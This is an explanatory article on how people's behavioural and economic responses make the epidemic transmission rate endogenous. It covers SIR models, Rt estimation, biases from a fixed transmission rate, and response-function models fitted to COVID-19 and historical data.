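# Endogenous transmission rates: how responses to health risk and economic incentives change the effective reproduction number

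## Reproduction numbers and the standard epidemic model

The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the average number of people one infected person infects at time t, given current behaviour, restrictions and immunity. Infections grow while Rt is above one and shrink while it is below one. Because most infections need some kind of contact, Rt changes when people meet more or less often. People tend to see fewer others when a disease is killing people nearby, and more when the danger fades or when they cannot afford to miss work. The course of an epidemic therefore depends partly on how people respond to it, and their response depends partly on wages, jobs and income support.

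Epidemiologists and economists have several ways of putting this response into a model, and they disagree about how much of the observed movement in Rt it explains. Most of the recent data come from COVID-19. Nearly all of the models build on the SIR model, a special case of the theory that W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published in 1927. (Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that people often credit the 1927 paper with the SIR model and nothing more, when its theory was far more general.)

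### The SIR model

The SIR model divides a population into susceptible people, infected people and people whom recovery or death has removed from the epidemic. S and I stand for the susceptible and infected shares of the population, so the removed share is 1 − S − I. Two rates move people between the groups. The transmission rate, β, is the rate at which one infectious person infects others when everyone else is susceptible. The recovery rate, γ, is the daily rate at which infected people stop being infectious, which makes the average infectious period 1/γ days. The equations are:

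dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

The term βSI is the incidence, the share of the population newly infected per day, and I is the prevalence, the share infected at a given moment. Incidence takes this form because the model assumes that people mix at random. Each infected person would infect β people a day if everyone were susceptible, but only a fraction S of the population can still catch the disease. A susceptible person's daily risk of infection is βI, which epidemiologists call the force of infection.

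Taking γI out of the second equation as a common factor gives a more useful form:

dI/dt = γ(Rt − 1)I, where Rt = (β/γ)S

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the value of Rt at the start of an epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible and nobody has changed their behaviour. In this model it equals the initial β divided by γ. Rt can then fall because β falls or because S shrinks. A common shortcut is to calculate Rt by multiplying R0 by the susceptible share, which is correct only if contact rates and precautions have not changed. *Infectious Disease Modeling*, an article in the Annual Review of Statistics and Its Application, explains this shortcut and its limits.

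### What people can change

The transmission rate is a product, β = c × p, where c is the number of contacts a person has per day and p is the chance of infection per contact. If people have ten contacts a day and each contact carries a 5% chance of infection, β is 0.5 per day. With an infectious period of five days, R0 is then 2.5.

People control c most directly, by staying at home or avoiding crowds. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, assign all changes in behaviour to c and hold p constant. This is a simplification, because p depends on masks, ventilation and distance as well as the biology of the pathogen. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2021), in *Behavior and the Transmission of COVID-19*, account for this with a separate term for anything that changes transmission at a given level of activity. They treat γ as a biological constant, although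 isolating sick people early has much the same effect as shortening the infectious period.

In the example, an epidemic in a fully susceptible population stops growing if people cut their contacts from ten a day to four, because Rt is then one. Once a fifth of the population is immune, five contacts a day are enough. Immunity and caution can substitute for each other in keeping Rt at one, but immunity is permanent in the SIR model, whereas people can go back to ten contacts a day at any time.

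### A worked epidemic with a fixed transmission rate

The standard textbook model holds β constant throughout the epidemic. Atkeson et al. set γ at 0.2 per day and note that if daily deaths initially grow by 30% a day, R0 is 2.5. At that rate, infections double about every 2.3 days.

Growth slows only because the epidemic runs out of susceptible people. Rt reaches one when S has fallen to 1/R0, or 40% of the population. The herd immunity threshold is the share no longer susceptible at that moment:

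threshold = 1 − 1/R0 = 60%

Once the epidemic crosses the threshold, each case produces fewer than one new case on average, but the epidemic continues because, as Diekmann and colleagues stress, many people are still infected and pass the disease on.

In the SIR model prevalence peaks at exactly this point. To find the height of the peak, divide the equation for I by the equation for S, which removes time and leaves dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0·S). Integrating from a start with almost nobody infected gives I = 1 − S + ln(S)/R0. Substituting S = 1/R0 then gives:

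peak prevalence = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0 ≈ 23%

Nearly a quarter of the population is infected at once, and close to 5% catch the disease every day.

The epidemic is over when I returns to zero. Setting I to zero in the same expression, and writing z for the share of people who have caught the disease by then, gives the final size equation:

1 − z = exp(−R0·z)

The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but trial and error gives z ≈ 89%. The left side is the share of people who escape infection. On the right, R0·z is the total force of infection that a person faces over the whole outbreak, and the exponential is the chance of escaping it, which must equal the share who escape.

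So 29% of the population catches the disease after the threshold, an excess that epidemiologists call overshoot. That is nearly as bad as it can get. A theorem in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) puts the maximum at 29.84% of the population, which corresponds to an R0 of about 2.15. The same formulas give very different epidemics for other values of R0:

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Peak prevalence | Final share infected |
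|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 23% | 89% |
| 4.0 | 75% | 40% | 98% |

Moving from the middle row to the top row requires a 40% cut in contacts throughout the epidemic. This lowers peak prevalence by almost three quarters, but the final share infected by only about a third. A temporary cut can do less to reduce the total. Gans (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of R = 1*, points out that unless infections have stayed at zero, the epidemic continues past the original herd immunity threshold once people return to normal. A temporary cut can still reduce the overshoot beyond that threshold.

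Many applied models add a fourth group, E, for exposed people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. This is the SEIR model:

dE/dt = βSI − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

Here σ is the daily rate at which exposed people become infectious. The herd immunity threshold and the final size do not change, but the epidemic grows more slowly. With β = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and an average of three days in the exposed group, infections at first grow by about 15% a day instead of 30%. The number of infectious people also peaks a little after the threshold is reached instead of exactly at it. Growth of 30% a day corresponds to an R0 of 2.5 in the SIR model and about 4.75 in this SEIR model, so an estimate of R0 from the growth rate depends partly on the model used.

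### Estimating Rt from cases and deaths

Nobody records infections as they happen, so statisticians infer Rt from reported cases or deaths. The usual method with cases divides today's new infections by a weighted sum of earlier ones. The weights, known as the generation interval, describe how likely an infected person is to infect someone one day later, two days later and so on. If every transmission took exactly five days, 1,200 new infections today against 1,000 five days ago would mean an Rt of 1.2. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, tested three common estimators on artificial data and recommended one of this form, developed by Anne Cori and colleagues, for tracking an epidemic in near real time. Atkeson and colleagues use deaths instead. In the SIR model with a constant fatality rate, daily deaths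 are proportional to prevalence, so Rt = 1 + g/γ whatever the fatality rate is, where g is the daily growth rate of deaths. With γ at 0.2, flat deaths mean an Rt of one, and deaths falling by 4% a day mean 0.8.

These estimates arrive late, and analysts have to smooth them. Reported cases rise and fall with the working week, a pattern that Marsh (2025), in *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic*, removes with a seven-day average. In the same data, reported cases trail the onset of symptoms by about five days, and symptoms trail infection by another five or six. Deaths lag by two to three weeks, according to Gostic and colleagues. Smoothing blurs sudden changes, which makes it harder to tell whether contacts fell before or after a government order. Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number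 so different?*, compared eight approaches on German COVID-19 data and got substantially different answers. Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026), in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, attribute most of the difference to the assumed generation interval and the width of the smoothing window. Assuming too short a generation interval pulls estimates towards one, which matters for claims that Rt settles near one. The error has no effect when Rt is exactly one, because infections are then flat and the weights make no difference.

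A person's risk of infection depends on prevalence as well as Rt, so even a perfect estimate of Rt is not enough to work it out. For example, suppose that 2% of people are infected in one town, where Rt is 0.8, and one person in 100,000 is infected in another, where Rt is 1.5. If nearly everyone is still susceptible and γ is 0.2, the daily risk of infection, βI, is about a thousand times higher in the first town, although its epidemic is shrinking. Because Rt describes only the direction and pace of an epidemic, someone deciding whether to eat in a restaurant has more reason to care about prevalence. Models of behaviour therefore usually assume that contacts depend on infections or deaths rather than on Rt itself.

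### Where the transmission rate comes from

All the results in the worked example depend on holding β constant. This assumption is convenient and may be reasonable for a mild disease that people don't try to avoid, but it is a strong one for a dangerous disease. Pant and colleagues find that it leads modellers to underestimate R0 and overestimate the final share infected.

A modeller can instead let β follow a path over time that is set outside the model, based on mobile phone data on travel, the dates of lockdowns, or a guess about when people will relax. Such a path is an exogenous transmission rate, as is a constant β. Modellers use outside data of this kind more than any other method of representing changes in behaviour, according to *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model*. An exogenous path works well for describing the past because, if it is flexible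 enough, it can reproduce almost any record of deaths. Atkeson and colleagues first use one to measure how transmission changed, then try to explain the changes.

A path for β fitted to past deaths can mislead when a modeller uses it to ask what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose the modeller doubles β throughout to estimate how many people would have died if the virus had been twice as infectious. This leaves people's contacts unchanged, even though far more of their neighbours would have been dying. An endogenous transmission rate avoids this problem because the model calculates β from its own state, such as current infections, deaths or employment, so simulated contacts fall if the simulated epidemic gets worse. However, the modeller must specify how strongly people respond, which is harder to measure than an infectious period. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024) give several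 reasons for this in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, including that the response can't be measured in a laboratory experiment and that it varies from place to place.

With an endogenous β, the epidemic and people's behaviour affect each other. When infections and deaths rise, people worry more and cut their contacts, which lowers transmission and, after some delay, infections and deaths. People then worry less and meet more, and transmission rises again. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan call this a balancing feedback because each change sets off a response in the opposite direction. *How complex behavioural contagion can prevent infectious diseases from becoming endemic* (2026) adds another route, in which caution itself spreads from person to person.

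The response in this loop need not be voluntary. A government that closes restaurants when deaths pass some level and reopens them when deaths fall also makes β depend on the state of the epidemic. Atkeson and colleagues use a single number to represent private caution and systematic policy together. The two cannot be separated using only data on deaths and transmission, so a good fit from a model with an endogenous β doesn't show that people would have done the same without orders.

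## How a fixed transmission rate distorts estimates and projections

If the transmission rate β is constant, infections can peak only when enough people have become immune. Many epidemics peak well before that point because people cut their contacts. A modeller who leaves that response out will misjudge R0 or the number of people who will catch the disease, or both, depending on which part of the epidemic the data come from.

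Suppose that in the earlier worked example, with an R0 of 2.5 and a γ of 0.2 per day, people stay at home as deaths rise, so that infections peak when only 10% of the population has caught the disease. Before anyone responds, infections grow by 30% a day. A modeller who fits a constant β to those first weeks gets R0 right but overestimates the share of people who will catch the disease, predicting 89%.

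Fitting the whole wave causes a different problem. In the SIR model, infections peak when the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/R0, so the model can fit an early peak only with a low R0 or with many people already immune. Suppose antibody surveys show that 10% of people had caught the disease by the peak. Then 1/R0 is 0.9 and R0 is about 1.1, which implies growth of only about 2% a day and misses the rapid early spread. If the modeller has only death counts, R0 can stay at 2.5, but then 60% of people must have caught the disease by the peak, six times the true share, and the estimated fatality rate must be about one-sixth of the true rate. The best fit to the whole curve tends to lie between these extremes, with an R0 that is too low and too many infections.

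### Projecting from early growth

Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz (2019), in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, compared an ordinary SIR model with one in which people reduce their contacts as current or cumulative cases rise. The two epidemics began at almost the same speed, but the one with a response ended with far fewer cases. They conclude that forecasters should not predict the final size from the initial speed alone. They also simulated a forecaster who revises predictions as new case counts arrive. When people in the simulated outbreak changed their behaviour, forecasts from the simple SIR model stayed poor, whereas the new data corrected the early errors of the model with a response.

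The direction of this error is a mathematical result. Pant and colleagues prove that, for a given R0, a response that lowers transmission can never increase the final size. A simplified version of the argument goes back to the final size equation, in which the share who escape infection is exp(−F) and F is the total force of infection, the sum of βI over time. Each person who catches the disease is infectious for 1/γ days on average, so prevalence adds up to z/γ over the whole epidemic, where z is the final share infected. If β never rises above its initial value, F is at most R0·z, and therefore:

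1 − z ≥ exp(−R0·z)

With a constant β, the two sides are equal. The inequality holds only for values of z up to the one that makes them equal, so z is at most 89% when R0 is 2.5.

The final size also has a lower bound, because an epidemic that people hold back only temporarily must still reach the herd immunity threshold. *Epidemics with Behavior* (2021) shows that the same is true when people stop distancing as infections approach zero. With an R0 of 2.5, the final size must therefore lie between 60% and 89% of the population, unless caution lasts, a vaccine arrives or the disease dies out first.

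Caley, Philp and McCracken (2007), in *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza*, estimated Rt from daily deaths in Sydney's 1919 influenza epidemic. They treated it as the product of R0, the susceptible share, and the fraction of normal infectious contact that people kept up. To find R0, they used three periods when they assumed people behaved normally: March, when the authorities had lifted the first restrictions and few people had died; a period between the two waves; and the weeks after mid-August, when the epidemic had faded.

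Caley and colleagues' preferred R0 is 1.76. With about 91% of the city susceptible at the start, an epidemic with unchanged contacts would have infected 59% of the population, but a survey of almost 107,000 workers found that 36.6% fell ill. Caley and colleagues attribute the difference to distancing. They estimate that people cut their infectious contacts by up to 38% in the first wave and 24% in the second, and that this saved about 260 lives per 100,000 people if deaths rise in proportion to infections. Rt in the final weeks is consistent with this explanation. If 59% of the population had been infected, Rt would have fallen to about 0.73 because few susceptible people would have remained. Their estimate is 0.95, which suggests that infections were already low when the city crossed the herd immunity threshold.

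Their method counts every fall in Rt that immunity can't explain as distancing, so the 38% includes the effect of closed theatres and compulsory masks as well as private caution. They suggest that official restrictions and exceptionally heavy rain in May may partly explain the bigger cut in the first wave. The standard formula also predicts too many infections for reasons other than behaviour. *Beyond R0* (2020) reports that the formula overpredicts outbreak size for six pathogens, and that a network model in which some people infect many more others than average gives smaller totals that better match past outbreaks.

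### Fitting a whole wave

The Sydney figures illustrate the error in R0 too. Suppose a modeller knew that about 91% of the city was susceptible at the start and that 36.6% caught influenza, and assumed constant contacts. The final size equation, adjusted for people who were already immune, would then give an R0 of 1.40 instead of 1.76.

Pant and colleagues looked for the same bias in COVID-19 deaths from 19 US states and the District of Columbia between 1 March and 1 July 2020. Their baseline is an SEIRD model (SEIR plus a group for people who have died) with a constant β. They compared it with three versions in which β falls as the daily death rate rises, exponentially in one of them. Each version adds one parameter, the responsiveness, and is identical to the baseline when that parameter is zero.

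The models were fitted with approximate Bayesian computation, which draws parameter values from plausible ranges, simulates daily deaths, keeps the values whose simulated deaths come close to the data, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The average exposed period was fixed at three days and the average infectious period at ten. R0, the initial prevalence, the fatality rate and the responsiveness were estimated separately for each location.

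Pant and colleagues kept only places with a clear first wave. From the 50 states and the District of Columbia, they dropped those with too few deaths, those where deaths peaked in the last three weeks of the period, and those where deaths in the final two weeks still averaged more than 40% of the peak. They also dropped Colorado because of a break in its death records. These rules make the estimates more reliable, but they exclude places where deaths levelled off instead of falling, a pattern that caution can produce. The exact selection seems to matter little for the comparison of fits. Their December 2025 preprint used 30 locations, and the models with a response fit better in at least 28 of them.

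In the published version, the data favoured a behavioural response over a constant β in at least 18 of the 20 places, whichever response curve Pant and colleagues used. They compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how well each model predicts the data after averaging over the plausible range of each parameter. For the model with the steepest response, the Bayes factors in the places where the data favoured it ranged from about 4 in New Jersey to more than 11,000 in the District of Columbia. The data favoured the constant β slightly in Iowa and by about 50 to 1 in New York. As Pant and colleagues acknowledge, a model with an extra parameter should usually fit better. Bayes factors penalise unnecessary flexibility, so they are better evidence here than the smaller errors alone.

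The constant β gave a lower R0 and a higher final size than the steepest response in all 20 locations. The gap in R0 ranged from 0.15 to 2.67, with a median of 1.26. If the baseline estimate of R0 is 2.0 and the true value is 3.26, people have to cut their contacts by 69%, rather than 50%, to stop growth at the start of the epidemic.

The gap in final size was much smaller, with a median of about 3 percentage points and a maximum of about 8, in Wisconsin. This is partly because people in these models go back to normal as deaths fall, so the epidemic has to continue at least to the herd immunity threshold, which is higher when R0 is higher. The final sizes describe an epidemic that runs until almost nobody is infected, with no vaccine, so they are not estimates of how many people had caught COVID-19 by July 2020.

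To check that the bias came from the constant β and not from poor data, Pant and colleagues generated artificial death curves from the models with a response, using parameters based on Massachusetts and a little random noise. They then fitted both kinds of model to these curves, whose true R0 and final size they knew. The model with a response recovered both values. The baseline underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew with the responsiveness. Because the response was built into the data, the experiment can't show that people in Massachusetts behaved this way, but it does show that leaving out a response is enough to produce both errors.

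New York's residents changed their behaviour a great deal, yet deaths there rose and fell almost symmetrically, without the slow decline that a strong response produces in these models. One possible reason is that New Yorkers stayed cautious, or under orders, after deaths had fallen, whereas in the models caution fades with the daily death count. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that a sharp decline could mean either a weak response or a very fast one, and that death data alone can't show which.

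### How general the two errors are

*Effects of adaptive protective behavior on the dynamics of sexually transmitted infections* (2015) also found an underestimate of R0, using a model in which people can be reinfected after they recover. A version with fixed contacts gave an R0 of 1.03 when the true value was 1.2. Without a behavioral response, prevalence in such a model settles at 1 − 1/R0, which is 17% for an R0 of 1.2 and 3% for 1.03. If caution keeps prevalence low, an analyst who ignores it will therefore estimate too low an R0.

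Johnsson, Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Structural Econometric Estimation of the Basic Reproduction Number for Covid-19*, reached a similar result by regression. They related the transmission rate to government restrictions, economic support and a threshold in reported cases that represents people's precautions, and in longer samples also to vaccination and the Delta variant. Their estimate of R0 is the intercept, the transmission expected when all of these are zero. It averages 4.7 across US states and 4.3 across 19 countries, but only 1.5 and 1.3 when the other factors are left out. The difference is much larger than in Pant and colleagues' study, probably because the data cover most of a year or more of reduced contact. Johnsson and colleagues add that using only the first weeks does not easily solve the problem, because health officials miss many early infections, which can also bias R0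 downwards.

The overestimate of the final size is less general. Pant and colleagues call the double bias an inevitable mathematical consequence of ignoring behaviour, but their theorem compares models with the same R0, whereas the fitted models have different R0s. If the fitted R0 is low enough, the model with a constant β will predict too few infections. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) found this when fitting models to simulated epidemics in which people had changed their behaviour. The models without a behavioural response gave an R0 of about one, and epidemics simulated from them infected fewer than ten people on average.

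Such a collapse was unlikely for Pant and colleagues because they ruled out any R0 below 1.2 and left the fatality rate free, so the baseline could match the recorded deaths with many mild infections. Antibody surveys would limit that freedom, because they show roughly how many people have caught the disease.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A projection with a constant β can still be useful if readers know what it assumes. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, whereas a scenario describes what would happen under stated conditions, which the modeller may think unlikely. People often mistake scenarios for forecasts, especially when the numbers are frightening.

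In September 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014). It projected that, without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases after correcting for underreporting. The two countries reported 24,802 cases over the whole epidemic, less than a twentieth of the smaller projection, according to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016).

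The same model, which Meltzer and colleagues fitted to data up to late August, gave predictions within 10% of the reported cases in each country about two weeks later. The error came from extending the trend for nearly five months. Cases were doubling about every 20 days, so the 16 weeks between the end of September and 20 January allowed more than five further doublings, which multiply the total almost fifty-fold. Meltzer and colleagues warned that people might spontaneously change how they cared for the sick or buried the dead, and suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate. They also wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out their promised measures.

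The projection was meant to show the consequences of a slow response. With the same model, Meltzer and colleagues estimated that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings with a reduced risk of transmission. In one scenario, each 30-day delay roughly tripled the number of daily cases at the peak. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) describes the estimates as "a warning and a call to action". The gap between the projection and the final count doesn't measure the effect of private caution, because treatment beds, safe burials and public fear all changed at about the same time. Other projections were also too high. Chretien et al., in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 published studies and found that most forecasts predicted many more cases than occurred.

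Imperial College London published the best-known COVID-19 scenario on 16 March 2020. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated individuals in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community, with an R0 of 2.4. They estimated that an unmitigated epidemic would infect 81% of people in Great Britain and the United States and kill about 510,000 and 2.2 million respectively. These estimates assumed no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour. They called that situation unlikely and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. When the UK government released the paper that June, it told readers to treat the results as illustrations under a set of assumptions, not as a forecast.

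A projection that assumes no change in behaviour can be useful for planning even if that assumption is unlikely. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that peak demand for critical care beds would be more than 30 times the supply in both Great Britain and the United States. Even if private caution had cut that peak by 90%, hospitals would have needed more than three times as many beds as they had, so the warning did not depend on assuming that nobody would react. A warning can also change the outcome it describes. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, modelled people who adjust their contacts in response to forecasts and found that a faster response greatly lowered the peak. A projection that turns out too high may therefore have helped prevent the outcome it described, although this also makes it hard to prove such a projection wrong.

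The unmitigated scenario is much less suitable as a baseline for measuring what a policy achieved. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that their best mitigation policy would halve deaths compared with the unmitigated epidemic, saving about 255,000 lives in Great Britain. But suppose that voluntary precautions alone would have reduced deaths to 350,000, and that the policy would still have brought them down to 255,000. The policy would then save only 95,000 lives, and using the unmitigated scenario as the baseline would wrongly attribute to it the 160,000 saved by voluntary precautions.

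## Transmission that falls as infections and deaths rise

To estimate how many lives a policy saved, a modeller needs to know how much people would have cut their contacts without it. The simplest approach is a response function, a formula that makes the transmission rate fall as infections, deaths or perceived risk rise. The modeller chooses the shape of the curve and uses past data to estimate how steep it is. A response function doesn't explain why people react or separate private caution from government orders, but it is simple enough to analyse on paper.

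### Early response functions

Vincenzo Capasso and Gabriella Serio published one of the first in 1978, after studying a cholera epidemic in the Italian city of Bari. They wanted their model to reflect people protecting themselves more when many others are infected, according to *An SIR-type epidemiological model that integrates social distancing as a dynamic law*. In the SIR model, a susceptible person's daily risk of infection, βI, doubles whenever prevalence doubles. Capasso and Serio made it level off instead. Kuniya (2021), in *Structure of epidemic models*, gives the usual version as:

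daily risk = β0·I / (1 + bI)

Here β0 is the normal transmission rate, and b is the responsiveness, which measures how strongly transmission falls as infections rise. Dividing both sides by I gives β = β0/(1 + bI). If b is 100, the transmission rate falls to half its normal value when 1% of people are infected. The daily risk stays below β0/b however many people are infected. Kuniya also describes a version that raises I in the denominator to a power greater than one. The risk then falls once prevalence is high enough, because people cut their contacts faster than infections grow.

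Capasso and Serio chose their formula because it reproduced a pattern they expected, without deriving it from a description of how people behave. *First Principles Modeling of Nonlinear Incidence Rates in Seasonal Epidemics* therefore describes it as "phenomenological", and the other formulas in this section are too. *The Behavioral SIR Model* instead derives the curve from individual choices, with people weighing what they lose by avoiding others against the danger of infection.

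The best-known response function of the COVID-19 pandemic appeared on the economist John Cochrane's blog. Cochrane (2020), in *An SIR model with behavior*, made the logarithm of β fall in a straight line as infections or deaths rise. With d for daily deaths per million people and a for the responsiveness, the version based on deaths is:

β = β0·exp(−a·d)

Cochrane used the logarithm because β can't be negative. The logarithm also reflects his view that the first cuts in transmission are easy, because people can first give up the gatherings where one person infects many others, and that later cuts are harder. He set R0 at 5 and chose a so that 50 daily deaths per million would cut transmission by 90%.

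In his simulation with a constant β, about half the population was infected at the peak. When people responded to current infections, the epidemic began at the same speed but levelled off with about 0.35% of people infected at any time. A response five times stronger gave a path of the same shape at a fifth of the height. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2022) used this formula to project the course of COVID-19, estimated the parameter a separately for each country, and found very large differences between countries.

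### Deaths, activity and transmission

Atkeson and colleagues get to the same formula in two steps. They begin with economic and social activity, Y, which they set to one before the epidemic. Activity falls exponentially as daily deaths rise:

Y = exp(−κd)

The number κ measures how sensitive activity is to deaths. Transmission then depends on activity:

β = β0·Y²

They square activity because a meeting needs two people. If everyone goes out half as often, people meet only a quarter as often. Substituting the equation for activity into the equation for transmission gives:

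β = β0·exp(−2κd)

This is Cochrane's formula with a = 2κ. For example, if every 5 daily deaths per million halve transmission, a is (ln 2)/5, or about 0.139, and κ is about 0.069, so each extra daily death per million reduces activity by almost 7%. At 5 daily deaths per million, activity is 71% of normal and transmission is 50%.

The exponent of two is an assumption. Only the product 2κ can be estimated from data on deaths and transmission, so the same data would fit equally well if transmission were proportional to activity and activity were twice as sensitive to deaths. The choice does not affect the course of the epidemic, but it changes how much economic activity falls. A 60% cut in transmission requires a 37% cut in activity with the square and a 60% cut without it.

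### Why infections peak early and then fall slowly

A phase diagram shows how this model behaves, with the susceptible share, S, on the horizontal axis and prevalence, I, on the vertical axis. An epidemic starts in the bottom right corner, where nearly everyone is susceptible and hardly anyone is infected. The epidemic's path never moves right, because S never rises in this model. It moves up when Rt is above one and down when Rt is below one.

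With a constant β and an R0 of 2.5, the boundary between rising and falling infections is a vertical line at S = 0.4, the herd immunity threshold. With a response function, Rt also depends on prevalence, so the boundary becomes a curve that starts at S = 0.4 on the horizontal axis and slopes upwards to the right. Infections rise below the curve, where there are too few deaths to make people cautious enough, and fall above it.

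The height of the curve at its right-hand edge, where everyone is susceptible, determines how early the epidemic peaks. Atkeson and colleagues assume that 0.5% of infected people die, so with γ at 0.2, a prevalence of 1% means 10 daily deaths per million. If transmission halves with every 5 additional daily deaths per million, the curve is at a prevalence of only 0.66% there. Infections therefore rise almost vertically until they meet the curve, then stop growing. In a simulation of this example, deaths peak at about 6.3 per million a day, when only 4% of people have caught the disease. With a constant β, they would peak at about 230 per million a day.

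After the peak, the epidemic moves slowly left along the curve, staying just above it. Each day a few more people become immune, which lowers the level of deaths needed to hold Rt at one. Deaths follow that level down, but because immunity builds slowly, Rt stays only slightly below one. In the example, deaths take about 20 weeks to fall from 6.3 to 5 per million a day, and Rt averages 0.99. This is a quasi-equilibrium, in which behaviour offsets growth and keeps infections roughly steady while immunity continues to build.

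The model also rules out a second wave. Infections could start rising again only if the path dropped below the curve. At any point on the curve, infections are momentarily flat while S is still falling, so the path moves straight left. Because the curve slopes down to the left, this takes the path back above it. Infections therefore rise once and then fall, dying out after S drops below 0.4. The final share infected in the example is about 61%, just above the herd immunity threshold.

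For the same reason, deaths can't fall quickly to a very low level while most people are still susceptible. In the example, deaths can't drop below about 6 per million a day after the peak until nearly a tenth of the population has caught the disease. Atkeson and colleagues point out that this contradicts what happened in Italy, Spain, Japan and New York, where deaths fell steeply to low levels after the first wave. The model also can't produce slow, steady growth of 2% to 5% a day for a month or more, as in Arizona, unless R0 is only about 1.2 or 1.3. With an R0 of 2.5, growth drops from 30% a day to below zero within about a month to six weeks, however strongly transmission responds.

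Repeated waves or a steep fall occur only if something changes or delays the response. Cochrane found that waves appear when people react to deaths, which lag infections, instead of to current infections. *The Impact of Fear and Behaviour Response to Established and Novel Diseases* (Kaur, Tyson and Moyles, 2024) models fear that spreads from person to person and fades, which can also cause delayed waves. Atkeson and colleagues instead add a wedge, a term that shifts transmission at a given level of deaths.

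### The steady level of deaths

The height of the curve has a simple formula. With a response function, Rt = R0·S·exp(−a·d). Setting Rt to one and taking logarithms gives the steady level of deaths:

d = ln(R0·S)/a

If R0 is 2.5 and transmission halves for every 5 daily deaths per million, deaths hold steady at 6.6 per million a day while almost everyone is susceptible. Once a fifth of the population is immune, the susceptible share S is 0.8, R0·S is 2, and the steady level falls to 5.

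If people are half as responsive, so that it takes 10 daily deaths per million to halve transmission, the steady level doubles, to 13.2 deaths per million a day at the start and 10 when S is 0.8. But the cut in transmission needed to hold Rt at one is 1 − 1/(R0·S), which doesn't depend on a. It is 60% at the start and 50% when S is 0.8, for both populations. The less responsive population therefore reduces its contacts just as much, but with twice as many people dying each day.

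This result doesn't depend on the exponential curve. *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes* (Lim, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rational form as Capasso and Serio, with deaths instead of infections: β = β0/(1 + a·d). The steady level of deaths is then (R0·S − 1)/a, which is again inversely proportional to the responsiveness, and the required cut in transmission is the same as before. The table compares steady daily deaths per million for two curves that both halve transmission at 5 deaths per million a day.

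| R0·S | Required cut in transmission | Exponential curve | Rational curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 5.0 | 80% | 11.6 | 20.0 |

The curves agree closely for moderate values of R0 but diverge for high ones, because extra deaths add less and less caution in the rational form. At 50 deaths per million a day, transmission would be 9% of normal on the rational curve and 0.1% on the exponential one. The exponential figure is hard to believe, since people still have to eat and live with their families. The two forms may therefore give quite different death tolls when a modeller fits them to a mild epidemic and uses them to simulate a severe one.

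Both forms also assume that people can always cut transmission further if deaths rise enough. Some recent models limit this reduction. In *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026), transmission falls along an S-shaped curve as reported cases rise, up to a maximum reduction. If people can't cut transmission by more than half and R0 is 2.5, Rt stays at 1.25 or above until immunity builds up. Infections then keep growing until at least a fifth of the population has caught the disease, however many people die.

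### Lives and livelihoods

If two countries have a similar R0 and few people in either are immune, they must cut transmission by about the same proportion to hold Rt at one, even if one has a hundred times as many deaths as the other. In January 2021, Hazhir Rahmandad and Tse Yang Lim argued in *Risk-driven responses to COVID-19 eliminate the tradeoff between lives and livelihoods* that every country therefore has to reduce contacts by a similar amount, but can choose the number of deaths at which it does so. Writing for a general audience with their colleague John Sterman, they said that countries don't face a stark choice between saving lives and saving livelihoods.

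They fitted an SIR model with an exponential response to daily cases and deaths in 118 countries, home to 7.05 billion people, up to 2 December 2020. The model includes a delay before people react and allows their responsiveness to change over time. They excluded Argentina, Jordan and Oman from the main comparison because the model estimated that so many people there had been infected that Rt would have been below one even with normal contacts.

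In the remaining 115 countries, the median contact level needed to hold Rt at one was 69% of normal, and nine countries in ten were between 52% and 87%. The median steady level of deaths was 1.5 per million a day, but nine countries in ten were between 0.03 and 17, a more than 500-fold range. If responsiveness were the same everywhere, a country that needed to cut contacts to 52% of normal would have fewer than five times as many deaths as one that needed to cut them to 87%. If the model is right, most of the variation in deaths must therefore come from differences in responsiveness, and only a small part from differences in R0 and immunity.

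Rahmandad and Lim found a correlation of −0.24 between the contact level and the logarithm of the death rate, so countries with more deaths had slightly fewer contacts, if anything. However, they calculated contact levels as 1/(R0·S) instead of measuring them directly. This formula doesn't depend on responsiveness, so the model nearly guarantees that there is no trade-off. The levels are also probably too high. The median of 69% implies that R0·S was only about 1.45, well below the usual estimates of R0 for COVID-19. They acknowledge that their estimates of R0 are probably too low because people in most countries were already taking precautions when local outbreaks began.

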